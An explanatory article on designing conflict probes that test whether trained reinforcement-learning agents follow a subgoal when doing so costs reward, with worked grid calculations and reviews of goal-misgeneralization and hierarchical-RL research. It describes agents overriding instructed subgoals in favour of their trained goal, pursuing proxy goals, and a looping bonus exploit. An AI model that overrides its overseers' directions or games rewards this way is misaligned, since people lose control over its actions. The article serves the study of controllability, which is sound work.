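# Testing whether a trained agent obeys a subgoal that costs it reward

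## What is being tested

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring a numerical reward. Researchers call the program an agent and whatever it acts on (a maze, a house, a robot's workbench, a computer) its environment. A person or another program can give a trained agent a subgoal, which is an intermediate point to pass through before going on to the end that earned reward in training. If the subgoal is on the way, the agent loses no reward by going there. The test is whether the agent still goes there when doing so makes the end later or less likely, so that following the direction and heading for the end require different actions.

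A *conflict probe* deliberately sets an agent's subgoal against its general goal to find out which one its behaviour follows. This matters because people who direct an agent through intermediate steps rely on it to follow those steps even when they are inconvenient. A delivery robot has to stop at the weighing station even when the station is out of its way, and a coding agent has to wait for a human's approval even when the work would go faster without it. Agents that run for hours meet many such steps, and OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) notes that the persistence of long-running models gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats it as a condition of control that general goals and the implementation goals below them work together.

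### Reward, return and policy

The agent trains in episodes, each a single run from start to finish. At every step, it observes the state of the environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. The designers decide what earns reward. For a robot in a maze, they might give 1 for reaching the exit and 0 for everything else.

The quantity that training pushes up is the return, which is the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less. If $r_n$ is the reward at step $n$ and $\gamma$ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1, then

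$$G = \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives on the tenth step adds about 0.35 to the return, and the same reward on the twentieth step adds about 0.12. (Textbooks often leave the first reward undiscounted, which multiplies every return by the same constant and doesn't change how routes compare.) In a maze like this one, delay lowers the return because of discounting. With $\gamma = 1$ and a single reward at the exit, the agent collects the same return whether it walks straight there or takes a detour, unless the episode runs out of time first.

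The policy is the function that training produces. It takes in what the agent observes and outputs an action, or a probability for each action, written $\pi(a \mid s)$ for action $a$ in state $s$. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers. Policy gradients, a common family of training methods, run the agent through many episodes and adjust those numbers so that actions followed by a high return become more probable in similar states. When training stops, the numbers stay fixed, and from then on the policy alone determines what the agent does. The reward is normally not among its inputs, so an experimenter could switch the reward off during a test without changing the agent's behaviour.

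### Policies that take a goal as input

A goal-conditioned policy, $\pi(a \mid s, g)$, chooses actions based on both the state $s$ and a goal $g$, which stands for a target state or a desired outcome. On a grid, $g$ can be as simple as a pair of coordinates. A policy of the form $\pi(a \mid s)$ has no separate input for such an instruction. Because the same network produces different actions for different values of $g$, designers don't have to train a separate policy for every task, as *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) cites Kaelbling's 1993 work for the idea. It also gives another early example, the lower level of "feudal" reinforcement learning, a 1992 scheme in which managers set tasks for subordinate learners.

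A goal can also have stages. *General agents contain world models* (2025) defines a class of goals, including instruction following, as ordered sequences of subgoals. It models the agent as choosing each action based on what has happened so far and the whole sequence, so an instruction such as "first this cell, then that one" is a single input. Other systems give the agent one subgoal at a time. In the grid experiments in *Learning user-defined sub-goals using memory editing in reinforcement learning* (Lee, 2022), the agent receives the nearest subgoal and, after reaching or passing it, receives the next one.

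This difference affects how to interpret a test's results. An agent that sees the whole sequence always has the final destination in its input, but if it sees one stage at a time, its goal input may not mention the final destination while the subgoal is active. In that case, any tendency to head there must come from what the policy learned in training or from something visible in the surroundings.

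Here, a *subgoal* is an intermediate state or step that someone outside the agent tells it to reach first. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) classes a key that opens the door to the exit as an instrumental goal, a subtask that the agent has to complete to reach its main objective. An instrumental goal differs from a subgoal because the agent may pursue it without being told to. The *terminal objective* is the outcome that was rewarded in training, whether or not anything inside the policy represents that outcome.

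### What the reward paid for and what the policy pursues

In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argued against assuming that a trained agent wants its reward. On his account, the learning algorithm uses reward to change the policy, making certain actions more likely in certain situations. Nothing in this process guarantees that the finished policy aims at reward, or even at the outcome the designers had in mind. His example is an agent that gets reward if and only if it reaches a goal state, where the goal is also the only red object around. Selecting for reward then selects just as strongly for reaching red things as for reaching the goal. The training record can't be used to distinguish the two, because they always occurred together in training.

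Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced the effect in a video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for touching a coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end. When the experimenters put the coin in random places, the agent still ran competently to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin. It had been rewarded for touching coins, but it behaved as if its goal were something closer to "move right". Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. A *proxy goal* is a feature that was correlated with reward in training and that the policy pursues instead of the reward.

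Turner limits his claim to one family of training methods and allows that some agents might come to care about reward itself. Convergence theorems also guarantee that certain algorithms reach a policy with the best possible return, under conditions that include trying every action in every state often enough. Turner replies that agents in the real world never explore so thoroughly, but a toy grid of a few dozen cells can meet the conditions. Even there, the theorems cover only the situations that training covered. If training never combined an instruction with a loss of return, the theorems don't determine what the policy does when a test combines the two.

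*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a December 2025 essay by Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, explains that many different motivations fit the same well-rewarded behaviour. An AI might pursue reward itself, pursue a distant end for which a good training record is useful, or run on a patchwork of narrow habits that together happen to score well. The essay uses "motivation" to describe what the system does with its inputs, without claiming that there is a motivation-shaped mechanism inside. The same caution applies to words like "obey" and "ignore" here. In a conflict probe, the subgoal conflicts with the reward that the designers gave. Anyone can calculate this conflict from the environment, but the calculation doesn't show whether the subgoal and the reward compete inside the policy.

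### The example grid

The example environment is a 7×7 grid, with cells written as (column, row) from (0,0) in the bottom left corner to (6,6) in the top right. The agent starts at (0,0) and moves one cell up, down, left or right at each step. There are no walls inside the grid. Reaching the final goal G, at (4,4), gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Every other step gives a reward of 0. The discount factor is 0.9 per step.

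```
row 6   C  .  .  .  .  .  .
row 5   .  .  .  .  .  .  .
row 4   B  .  .  .  G  .  .
row 3   .  .  .  .  ↑  .  .
row 2   .  .  .  .  ↑  .  .
row 1   .  .  .  .  ↑  .  .
row 0   S  →  →  →  A  .  .
col     0  1  2  3  4  5  6
```

Without a subgoal, the agent goes right along the bottom row and then up, which is its *default path*. Seventy routes reach G in the minimum of eight moves, and the reward doesn't favor any of them over the others, so the agent's habit of going right first is an accident of its training. The experimenter can name any of three cells as a subgoal: A at (4,0), B at (0,4) or C at (0,6). Only A is on the default path.

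Suppose the experimenter tells the agent to visit A first, and it does. An agent that follows every subgoal would do this, but so would one whose training left its goal input disconnected from its actions, so that it walks right and then up whatever it is told. The visit to A has probability 1 under either hypothesis, so observing it doesn't change the odds between them, even if the run is repeated a thousand times. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* includes the general point in its definition of control, which requires that outcomes are "not a foregone conclusion". The two agents would behave differently if told to visit B or C, because the one with the disconnected input never enters either cell.

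### Three questions for a sound test

Testing whether the subgoal changed the agent's behaviour requires a comparison with what the agent does when nobody has named the subgoal cell. Langosco and colleagues needed the same kind of comparison for their coin, because an agent that ignores the coin will still bump into a randomly placed one now and then. They worked out how often a policy would collect the coin if it couldn't see it, and compared the real results with that figure.

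An agent may go to a cell without being told to, either by chance or because an object there looks like a goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes two grids designed to test whether such an object affects the route. One has a key but no door, and the other has two equally short paths, one of which contains a useless key. The paper conjectures that associations from training, such as the one between keys and progress in games, can conflict with the task in the prompt and are not always suppressed. If cell B held a key, an agent might go there because of the key, regardless of any instruction to visit B.

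If the experimenter names subgoal C and the agent takes its usual route to the final goal G, it may have pursued G instead of following the instruction, or it may have been unable to comply. An agent that spent its whole training in the bottom and right of the grid may not have learned how to reach the top left corner. Langosco and colleagues separate these two kinds of failure on a grid of their own. A policy that had learned to reach a fixed goal from a fixed start could fail while still able to navigate, by travelling reliably to the old goal position after the goal had moved. It could also lose its ability to navigate and get stuck as soon as the start moved.

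Published tests don't always distinguish an agent that can't reach a subgoal from one that can but doesn't. Lee's agent passed through most of the subgoals he set but missed some that required a zig-zag or a long trip back. A follow-up paper, *A Fully Controllable Agent in the Path Planning using Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, 2022), offers two explanations. It says that the earlier method took its training examples from only one direction of travel, and that an agent can ignore subgoals that get in the way of the final goal. The agent was unable to comply under the first explanation but may have been able to under the second, and a plot of its path would show the same missed subgoals either way.

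An *override* occurs when the agent receives a subgoal it could reach but pursues something else. The term implies no motive. To identify an override, the experimenter must first show that the agent can reach the subgoal. Even then, if the agent is told to visit C but walks from (0,0) to G, the behaviour could have several causes, all of which produce the same eight moves on this grid. The policy might represent the location of G and favour getting there soon. It might contain little more than a fixed sequence of four moves right and four moves up. It might head for a proxy, such as a colour that only the goal cell had in training. Or training might have given the goal input too little influence to overcome a strong habit.

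An experimenter has to change the layout so that they predict different paths. Moving G to (2,4) would be enough to test for the groove, because an agent following it would still go to (4,4). Langosco and colleagues ran a similar test in CoinRun, where "move right" and "move to the end wall" fitted the agent's behaviour equally well. They made the wall permeable, and all 114 times the agent reached it, the agent continued through to the other side.

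## Building a subgoal that costs the agent reward

An experimenter can tell whether a subgoal conflicts with the reward before running any agent, because this depends only on the environment and the return the agent was trained to maximize. The *compliance cost* of a subgoal is the best possible return from the start minus the best possible return among routes that visit the subgoal. Both are returns that a perfect agent would get, so the compliance cost doesn't depend on how well the tested agent navigates.

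### The price of a detour

Take an environment where the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal $g$. A route of $n$ steps earns a return of $\gamma^n$, so the shortest route earns the most. If $d(s,g)$ is the fewest steps from the start $s$ to the goal, the best return is $\gamma^{d(s,g)}$, a relation that Jeon and Lee (2026), in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, use to convert between returns and distances. An agent that has to visit a subgoal $w$ first can do no better than a shortest route to $w$ followed by a shortest route from $w$ to $g$. The compliance cost is therefore

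$$\gamma^{d(s,g)} - \gamma^{d(s,w)+d(w,g)}$$

Let $k = d(s,w) + d(w,g) - d(s,g)$ be the number of extra steps. The agent then loses $\gamma^{d(s,g)}(1-\gamma^k)$ in return, and dividing by the best return gives the relative loss, $1-\gamma^k$. The relative loss depends on the length of the detour and the discount factor, but not on how far away the goal is. With $\gamma = 0.9$, four extra steps reduce the return by 34% whether the shortest path is 8 steps or 80, though the absolute loss in the 80-step case is less than 0.0001.

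On the example grid, the three subgoals come out as follows.

| Subgoal | On the default path? | Fewest steps to G through it | Best return | Compliance cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (4,0) | yes | 4 + 4 = 8 | 0.430 | 0 |
| B (0,4) | no | 4 + 4 = 8 | 0.430 | 0 |
| C (0,6) | no | 6 + 6 = 12 | 0.282 | 0.148 (34%) |

The extra steps $k$ can't be negative, because no route through the subgoal can be shorter than the shortest route. *NFTR* (Bao, Lei and colleagues, 2026) calls a closely related quantity triangle slack and estimates it from a learned distance function. The slack is zero exactly when the subgoal lies on a shortest route, as measured by that function. The method trains an agent to choose its own subgoals and gives less weight to those with a lot of slack, which are the kind a conflict probe needs.

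If moves sometimes go wrong, the experimenter has to compare expected returns rather than just count steps. Even A would slightly lower the expected return on a slippery grid, because an agent that slid upwards before reaching A would have to come back down for it. Bao and colleagues note that in such worlds the best return is at least the product of the best returns for the two legs, but no longer always equal to it.

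The same detour lowers the return by a different percentage under other reward schemes. Suppose each step earns −1 until the agent reaches the goal. *Test-Time Graph Search for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the best return under this scheme as $-(1-\gamma^d)/(1-\gamma)$ for a goal $d$ steps away, which makes the trip through C 26% worse than the direct one at $\gamma = 0.9$. Without discounting, the best return is minus the distance, as *Search on the Replay Buffer* (2019) shows, so the detour through C lowers it from −8 to −12, which is 50% worse. All three figures are for the same four extra steps, so percentages from different reward schemes aren't comparable.

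### Off the path and costly are different things

B and C both lie off the default path, so a visit to either would be obvious in a plot of the agent's route. Visiting B doesn't reduce the agent's return, so even an agent that only maximised return could go there. B therefore tests responsiveness, meaning whether the instruction changes the route at all. Visiting C reduces the agent's return by a third, so it tests obedience under conflict.

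The two results are most useful together. An agent that goes to B when told to but not to C responds to instructions, and either won't give up 34% of its reward or can't find its way to the top left corner. If it goes to neither, its failure to go to C is no evidence about how it handles a conflict between instruction and reward, since the instruction had no effect even when following it lost the agent no reward. If it goes to C but not to B, which would be unexpected, the experimenter should look for something about C that attracts the agent without any instruction.

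*Evaluating LLM Agent Adherence to Hierarchical Safety Principles* (Potham, 2025) used a pair of this kind to test six language models moving around a 4×4 grid. The models had a standing rule to always pick up a yellow ball before opening any door. In one layout, getting the ball first was also the most efficient route. In the other, a key lay closer than the ball, so following the rule made the trip less efficient. The models hadn't been trained on this grid, so the rule competed with a task in the prompt instead of a trained reward. All six averaged 100% adherence to this rule across the scenarios, so the pair doesn't show how much efficiency a model would have to lose before it stopped following the rule.

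### When the default path is itself costly

The example agent's default path is as short as possible, but trained agents often take longer paths. A second agent might walk right to the wall at (6,0), up to (6,4) and then left to G, which takes 12 steps and earns 0.282 with no subgoal. Jeon and Lee define the suboptimality of a route as the number of steps it takes minus the fewest possible, so this route has a suboptimality of 4.

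If the experimenter tells this agent to visit (6,0), the compliance cost is 0.148, the same as for C. The agent will go there, but it would do so without the instruction. If the experimenter names C and the agent takes an efficient route through it, the agent reaches G in 12 steps and gets its usual return, whereas a perfect agent would lose 34% of its return by visiting C. Following an instruction to visit B could even raise this agent's return from 0.282 to 0.430.

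The experimenter has to measure both the compliance cost, which comes from the map, and the change in the agent's own return between runs with and without the subgoal. Testing the agent on short trips won't reveal a wasteful habit. Jeon and Lee prove that a route is at least as suboptimal as its two parts added together, and it can be much worse. The second agent's walks from (0,0) to (6,0) and from (6,0) to G are each as short as possible, so all four of its wasted steps come from joining them.

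The agent's own return can also fall by far more than the compliance cost. Lee tested subgoals in a world of keys and doors where one cell carried a penalty of 10, and his agent sometimes walked through that cell while following them. The compliance cost excludes this penalty if there is a route around it, because a perfect agent would take that route. Potham uses "cost of compliance" for a loss in the agent's actual performance, measured as the drop in how often it finishes the task. When red tiles blocked the direct route and a rule forbade stepping on red, the average success rate fell from 80% to 14%, although a perfect agent would have taken a safe detour and finished every time. The drop reflects both the added difficulty of the detour and the models' trouble planning it.

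### Graded costs

On the example grid, each row or column that a subgoal lies beyond G adds two steps, so the experimenter can vary how much reward the agent loses by obeying.

| Extra steps | Example subgoal | Best return | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0,4) | 0.430 | 0% |
| 2 | (0,5) | 0.349 | 19% |
| 4 | (0,6) | 0.282 | 34% |
| 6 | (5,6) | 0.229 | 47% |
| 8 | (6,6) | 0.185 | 57% |

Suppose the experimenter tests only (6,6), and the agent heads straight for G. The agent might refuse every detour, or it might accept any that loses it less than half its return. Plotting the rate of obedience against the reward lost separates these cases. If the rate is high when the agent loses nothing and falls as the loss grows, something that varies with the loss is affecting its behaviour. If the rate is low even when the agent loses nothing, lost reward can't be the explanation. If the rate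 stays high throughout, any limit lies beyond the losses tested. The loss can be as high as 100%, as in one of Potham's layouts, where red tiles surround the goal completely and a model that keeps to the rule can't finish the task.

The cells in the table that lose the agent more reward are also farther away, so an agent might fail to reach (6,6) because it has had little practice in that corner. One way to avoid this is to keep the subgoal at C and move the goal instead. With G at (4,6), C is on a shortest route, so going there loses no reward. Moving G down the column one cell at a time, to (4,5), (4,4), (4,3) and (4,2), produces the same relative losses as in the table (19%, 34%, 47% and 57%), while the walk to C stays at six steps. This works only if training included G in all those positions, since an agent that always found it in one place may keep going there.

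Averaging across agents can also mislead, so it is worth plotting each agent separately. If ten agents each stop obeying abruptly, but at ten different amounts of lost reward, their average is a gentle slope that describes none of them. Lee's missed subgoals, which needed a zig-zag or a long trip back, seem to belong at the end of a curve where obeying loses the most reward. But he showed example routes without measuring obedience at known losses, so they can't be used to draw one.

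### How a conflict can fail to be one

The simplest fault is a reward that doesn't penalise delay. *Exercises 06*, a problem sheet from the Technical University of Munich, describes a robot that earns 1 for escaping from a maze and 0 at all other times, with no discounting. After training for a while, the robot shows no improvement. Following a subgoal in that maze wouldn't reduce the robot's reward, as long as it still escaped.

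A weak penalty for delay is almost as bad as none. MiniGrid, an open-source package of small grid worlds, gives a successful agent a reward of 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / steps allowed), according to *BabyAI* (2018). *Teacher-student curriculum learning for reinforcement learning* (2022) calculates that in a level that allows 640 steps, an 18-step route earns 0.9747 and a 28-step route earns 0.9606. The ten extra steps reduce the reward by only 1.4%, so an agent that takes this detour on request gives up very little. But if the training algorithm also discounts by 0.99 per step, the same detour reduces the return by about 11%. Experimenters can check the size of the loss by calculating it from the return that the algorithm actually maximised, which may differ from the score that the environment reports.

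Whether two routes tie depends on what counts as a step. On the example grid, every cell in the square between the start and G lies on some shortest route. Of the 70 shortest routes, 36 cross the middle cell, (2,2), so an agent choosing among them at random would cross it about half the time without being told to. This is one reason to measure a baseline rate. In MiniGrid, however, turning is also an action. An agent that starts out facing right would need nine actions to reach G through A and ten through B, because the route through B has an extra turn. Going through B would then reduce the agent's discounted reward by 10% at $\gamma = 0.9$. To check for ties, the experimenter should count the agent's real actions and confirm that the shortest route through the subgoal takes more of them than the shortest route overall.

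A subgoal may also work as a hint about where the reward is. Lee made training subgoals from episodes whose total reward was in the top 1% of the last 1,000, so they tended to lie on routes that had led to high reward. One of his agents never reached the target during training, but reached it or came very close when he led it through a series of subgoals.

For example, suppose that in training the reward was at the named subgoal in a fraction $p$ of episodes and at (4,4) in the rest, and that the agent couldn't see which. If the agent is told to visit C, going there first and then to (4,4) has an expected return of $0.9^6 p + 0.9^{12}(1-p)$, while going to (4,4) first and then to C has an expected return of $0.9^8(1-p) + 0.9^{14}p$. Going to C first is better whenever $p$ is above about 0.33. The visit would then look like costly obedience even though it was also the best way to earn reward.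 To prevent this, the experimenter can place training subgoals independently of the reward and keep G visible during the test.

Time limits can exaggerate a conflict or remove it. If the example agent has 12 steps or more, going through C reduces its return by 34%. With a limit of 8 to 11 steps, it can reach G directly but not through C, so it loses the whole return by following the subgoal. With 7 steps or fewer, it can't reach G by any route, so its return is 0 whether or not it follows the subgoal.

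The agent may still set off for G in that last case, which would look like an override. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) produced this behaviour on a grid with rewards of 50 and 20 in opposite corners, a penalty of 1 for each move and only three steps per episode. An agent that received the remaining time as an input learned to stay put when it couldn't reach either reward. An agent without that input headed for the nearest reward anyway, because its training had mixed together situations that differed only in the time left. The limit should therefore allow for the whole trip through the subgoal, plus the steps the agent usually wastes. If the experimenter wants the limit itself to make the subgoal reduce the agent's reward, the agent needs to receive the remaining time.

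Finally, an unreachable subgoal has no compliance cost, because there is no route through it to compare with the direct one. Two of Potham's layouts deliberately make the subgoal unreachable, since the ball is behind a locked door and the rule forbids opening any door before picking up the ball. In *One Subgoal at a Time*, Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025) gave agents a choice between reaching a spot that was both blue and green and reaching a magenta region. Blue and green never overlapped, so the first option was impossible, and agents built with earlier methods got stuck on it. Guo and colleagues' agent switches to another subgoal after a timeout, which they set somewhat above the longest time any subgoal took once training had settled.

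Guo and colleagues point out that, in general, nobody can tell in advance whether a subgoal is achievable without a model of the environment. An experimenter who built the grid has such a model and can search outwards from the start until the search reaches the subgoal or runs out of cells. This search should treat G as closed, because entering G ends the episode. A second search, from the subgoal to G, will detect one-way doors that cut the subgoal off from G. Without a map, a timeout only suggests that the subgoal is impossible, since a slow agent can also trigger it. A successful search shows only that a route exists. Finding out whether this particular agent can follow it takes a competence control, a run in which nothing competes with the subgoal.

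## How training decides what a subgoal can outweigh

Whether a trained agent will take a detour that loses it task reward depends on what else its training rewarded. Some designers reward the part of the agent that chooses actions only when it reaches subgoals. Others add a subgoal reward to the task reward, or train one network on subgoals and another on the final goal. These arrangements lead to different predictions about cell C on the example grid, and under some of them the network that moves the agent to C loses none of the reward it was trained on.

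### Reward for the subgoal alone

Hierarchical reinforcement learning divides an agent into levels. A higher level, often called the manager, picks subgoals, and a lower level, the worker, picks actions meant to reach them. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of the field, traces one family of these methods back to Dayan and Hinton's *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1993). In that design, each region of a maze has its own manager, which can give an order to move to a neighbouring region or to search the current one for the goal. Each region is divided into smaller regions with their own managers, down to single squares.

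Under *reward hiding*, a manager rewards the level below for achieving the subgoal it was set, whether or not that helps with the manager's own task. A subordinate that misses its subgoal gets no reward, even if it happens to achieve what the manager needed.

Suppose a worker on the example grid learns under this rule, earning 1 for reaching whichever cell the manager names and nothing for reaching G. When told to visit C, it can earn $0.9^6 = 0.531$ by going straight there, but it earns 0 if it enters G first, because that ends the episode. The worker's return doesn't include the reward at G, so the 0.148 loss from compliance falls only on the manager. A well-trained worker should go to any subgoal it can reach, and a plot of its obedience against the task reward lost should be flat. A visit to C isn't really a conflict probe for this worker, because following the subgoal raises the return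 it was trained to maximize.

The feudal design also hides information, so a subordinate doesn't receive its manager's own task as an input. Dayan and Hinton acknowledge that a subordinate with that information could sometimes do better by bypassing its manager. They also say their scheme can be very inefficient, since each subordinate has to learn every task its manager might set, useful or not. In return, the trained system could move between regions in ways that weren't part of any route to the current goal. They measured how many steps the system took to reach the goal, but not how often its lower levels did as ordered.

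Current methods often keep the same division of rewards. In *S3* (2026) and *Hierarchical Soft Actor-Critic for Sparse-Reward Long-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the worker's reward depends on how close it gets to its assigned subgoal, while the manager receives the environment's reward.

The flat curve depends on how the designers write the subgoal reward. A common version gives the worker −1 for every step until it reaches the subgoal and 0 for the step that gets there. On the example grid, entering G ends the episode and so stops the penalties. A worker told to visit C takes five penalties, for a return of −4.10. Walking to G instead would bring eight penalties and a return of −5.70, so C is still the better choice. A worker told to visit (6,6) would take eleven penalties, for a return of −6.86, so it does better by walking to G. An observer would see the agent abandon a subgoal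 that reduces its reward and go to its final goal, although G had never given this worker any reward. An experimenter can check for this by making another cell end the episode as well and seeing whether the agent heads for whichever exit is nearer.

*Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (Levy, Platt and colleagues, 2017) uses this step penalty, but its learning rule sets future value to zero only when the worker reaches its own subgoal, so the worker can't avoid the penalty by stopping anywhere else.

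### Penalties for missed subgoals

Hierarchical Actor-Critic, the method Levy and colleagues introduce, also penalizes missed subgoals, and the penalty falls on the level that proposed the subgoal. The level below has at most H actions to reach it. In 30% of cases the algorithm tests the proposal by having the lower levels act without the random noise they normally use to explore. If they miss, the level that proposed the subgoal receives a reward of −H. With five actions per subgoal, for example, that level receives −5, while the level below gets only its usual −1 per step.

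Without these tests, the upper levels learned to propose subgoals too far away for the lower ones to reach. Penalising every miss, including those that exploration noise might have caused, also lowered performance. Levy and colleagues think this was probably because the upper levels learned to set subgoals that were too close.

*Strict Subgoal Execution* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) also corrects the manager rather than making the worker more obedient. It ends a training episode as soon as the worker misses its subgoal, and records a return of zero for the decision to set that subgoal. In a separate record, it credits the last waypoint the worker reached. The route planner also learns to avoid places where the worker tends to fail. In the best-performing setting, it multiplies the length of a path segment by five times the failure rate at the segment's far end, whenever that multiplier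 is more than one, so a 40% failure rate doubles the segment's apparent length.

In one of Hwang and colleagues' nine tasks, a simulated four-legged robot has to collect two keys before it can finish. The trained manager solved this with three subgoals, one for each key and one for the goal. Versions that dropped the record of failures, or used a standard method that relabels failures as successes, didn't learn the task at all. The robot can't finish without the keys, so fetching them loses no task reward. The success rates measure whether the robot finishes, not what the worker does with a subgoal that makes finishing later or less likely. Hwang and colleagues also note that their penalty can make the manager conservative, so they add a separate exploration policy.

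*Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) adjusts the manager more gently, by adding a reward for proposing subgoals that aren't too hard to reach. After such training, a worker may miss very few subgoals because its manager has stopped setting difficult ones. An experimenter who replaces the manager and sets C as the subgoal may be asking for something the manager had learned never to propose. If the worker then fails to reach C, a likely reason is lack of practice.

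The training records don't help to measure obedience either, because several of these methods rewrite them. When a worker misses its subgoal, Hierarchical Actor-Critic stores an extra record that replaces the subgoal with the place the worker reached. *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018) replaces an old subgoal with whichever of ten candidates makes the worker's past actions most probable under its current policy. Because both methods choose the new subgoals to match what the worker did, an experimenter has to keep the original ones to find out how often the worker obeyed.

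### Adding a subgoal reward to the task reward

FeUdal Networks, a later system built on Dayan and Hinton's idea, relaxes reward hiding. In *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017) train the worker to maximise $R + \alpha R^I$, where $R$ is the return from the environment, $R^I$ is the return from following the manager's goals, and $\alpha$ is the weight on $R^I$. The worker can gain task reward by leaving its subgoal, so whether it does depends partly on the size of the subgoal reward.

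On the example grid, suppose the agent still earns 1 at G but also earns a bonus $b$ the first time it reaches the named subgoal. The bonus at C arrives after six steps and the reward at G after twelve, or after eight if the agent goes straight there. Going through C gives the higher return when

$$0.9^6\,b + 0.9^{12} > 0.9^8$$

The difference between the last two terms is the compliance cost, so the condition is $0.531b > 0.148$, or $b > 0.279$. A bonus of 0.3 should send a well-trained agent to C, and a bonus of 0.25 should send it straight to G. For any subgoal $w$ and goal $g$ from start $s$, the bonus has to exceed

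$$\gamma^{d(s,g)-d(s,w)} - \gamma^{d(w,g)}$$

With a bonus above this threshold, the agent gains more from the bonus than it loses from G, so the visit doesn't lower its total reward. With a smaller bonus, a perfect agent overrides the subgoal. Either result reflects how the designers weighted the two rewards and isn't evidence of a general tendency to follow instructions. The same training method would have given the opposite result with $b$ on the other side of the threshold.

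The threshold also depends on more than the relative loss. Naming subgoals farther beyond G produces the same percentage losses as keeping the subgoal at C and moving G down its column, but the two methods require different bonuses at the two larger losses.

| Relative loss of task reward | Bonus needed when the subgoal moves | Bonus needed when G moves |
|---|---|---|
| 19% | 0.139, subgoal at (0,5) | 0.139, G at (4,5) |
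| 34% | 0.279, subgoal at (0,6) | 0.279, G at (4,4) |
| 47% | 0.643, subgoal at (5,6) | 0.422, G at (4,3) |
| 57% | 0.868, subgoal at (6,6) | 0.570, G at (4,2) |

A perfect agent with a bonus of 0.5 would accept a 47% loss when the subgoal is at C but not when it is at (5,6). The bonus at (5,6) arrives after eleven steps instead of six, so discounting shrinks it more. An experimenter who saw only the percentages might think the agent was inconsistent.

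The threshold also depends on the worker's discount factor, which Vezhnevets and colleagues allow to differ from the manager's. If it is 0.99 per step, the bonus at C needs to exceed only 0.039. The agent must also be able to collect the bonus only once. If it could collect the bonus on every visit, with no time limit, then for any bonus above about 0.154 the best policy would be to step back and forth between C and a neighbouring cell forever, and the agent would score perfectly on visits to C but never reach G.

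These thresholds don't translate into a value of $\alpha$ for FeUdal Networks, because their subgoals are directions rather than places. At each step, the worker's extra reward depends on how closely its recent movement matches the directions the manager has set over the last ten steps. The worker can earn some of this reward by heading the right way for a while and then turning away. The directions are also defined in an internal space that the manager learns, so a person can't simply enter the coordinates of C.

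The network's design guarantees that the manager's goal always has some influence on the worker's action probabilities. This rules out the agent from the first section whose goal input had no connection to its behaviour. But the influence could be too weak to change where the agent ends up.

Designers mix the rewards because it helps the agent learn. A version of FeUdal Networks whose worker learned from the subgoal reward alone scored lower than the full system. Higher values of $\alpha$ went with higher scores on two Atari games, Gravitar and Amidar, but on other games the best value could be below 1, the highest value tested. *Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead puts a coefficient $\zeta$ (zeta) on the task reward, and finds that giving the worker any task reward speeds up learning. On the example grid, with a subgoal reward of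 1, going through C would remain the better route until $\zeta$ reached about 3.6. Agents that follow route instructions through houses can get a similar mix, with part of their reward given for keeping to the described route.

Neither paper measures how often the worker leaves its subgoal to collect task reward. The closest thing to such a test is a demonstration in the Atari game Seaquest. Vezhnevets and colleagues recorded goals the manager had set, picked one, and fed it to the worker for a whole episode. Different goals kept the player's submarine in different parts of the screen, and one sent it up for air. This shows that the worker responds to its goal input, but not how many points it would give up to follow a goal.

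### One network or two

Lee's two papers on user-defined subgoals let us compare an agent that has one network for both goals with an agent that has a network for each. In the earlier paper, Lee trains the agent with a method he calls memory editing. After high-scoring episodes and some others picked at random, the program divides the agent's route into stretches and labels the end of each stretch as the subgoal for the steps before it. With stretches of 100 steps, the agent's position at step 100 becomes the subgoal for the previous 99. The program adds an extra reward to these edited steps, stores them in a second memory, and then trains a single policy network from both memories. The chance of learning from the edited memory rises from 0.1% at the start of training to 50% at the end.

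So although the memories are separate, this is a mixed-reward agent. Lee doesn't give the size of the additional reward, so the threshold can't be calculated, but the size may not have mattered much. Every subgoal in the edited memory was a place the agent had already passed through. On the simpler of Lee's two maps, the agent could reach the target within the first 5,000 of its 50,000 training episodes, so most of its recorded routes probably led there. Heading for the subgoal would then usually have required the same actions as heading for the target. In this kind of training the two rewards rarely conflict, and almost any positive bonus would fit the examples. A threshold predicts behaviour only if training included subgoals that were worth refusing.

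This helps to explain the failures on zig-zag routes. Lee writes that the agent never learned such routes because it didn't need to zig-zag or go back a long way to reach the target. It did respond to subgoals in simpler cases. For example, the farther left he put the subgoal from the starting point, the more likely the agent was to move left there. He also found it hard to balance the two kinds of training. If the agent practised subgoals too often, it could settle into a poor policy, and if it practised them too rarely, it didn't learn to recognise them.

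None of Lee's experiments isolates his suggestion that this agent ignores subgoals that get in the way of the final goal. One supports his other explanation, that the agent had practised in only one direction. In that experiment, Lee trained a separate network on subgoals, using only forward routes. It also failed to reach subgoals on its right and kept trying to go left, as the recorded routes mostly had. This network had not been trained as the final-goal policy, so one-sided experience was enough to produce the failure. The earlier agent may have missed subgoals for the same reason.

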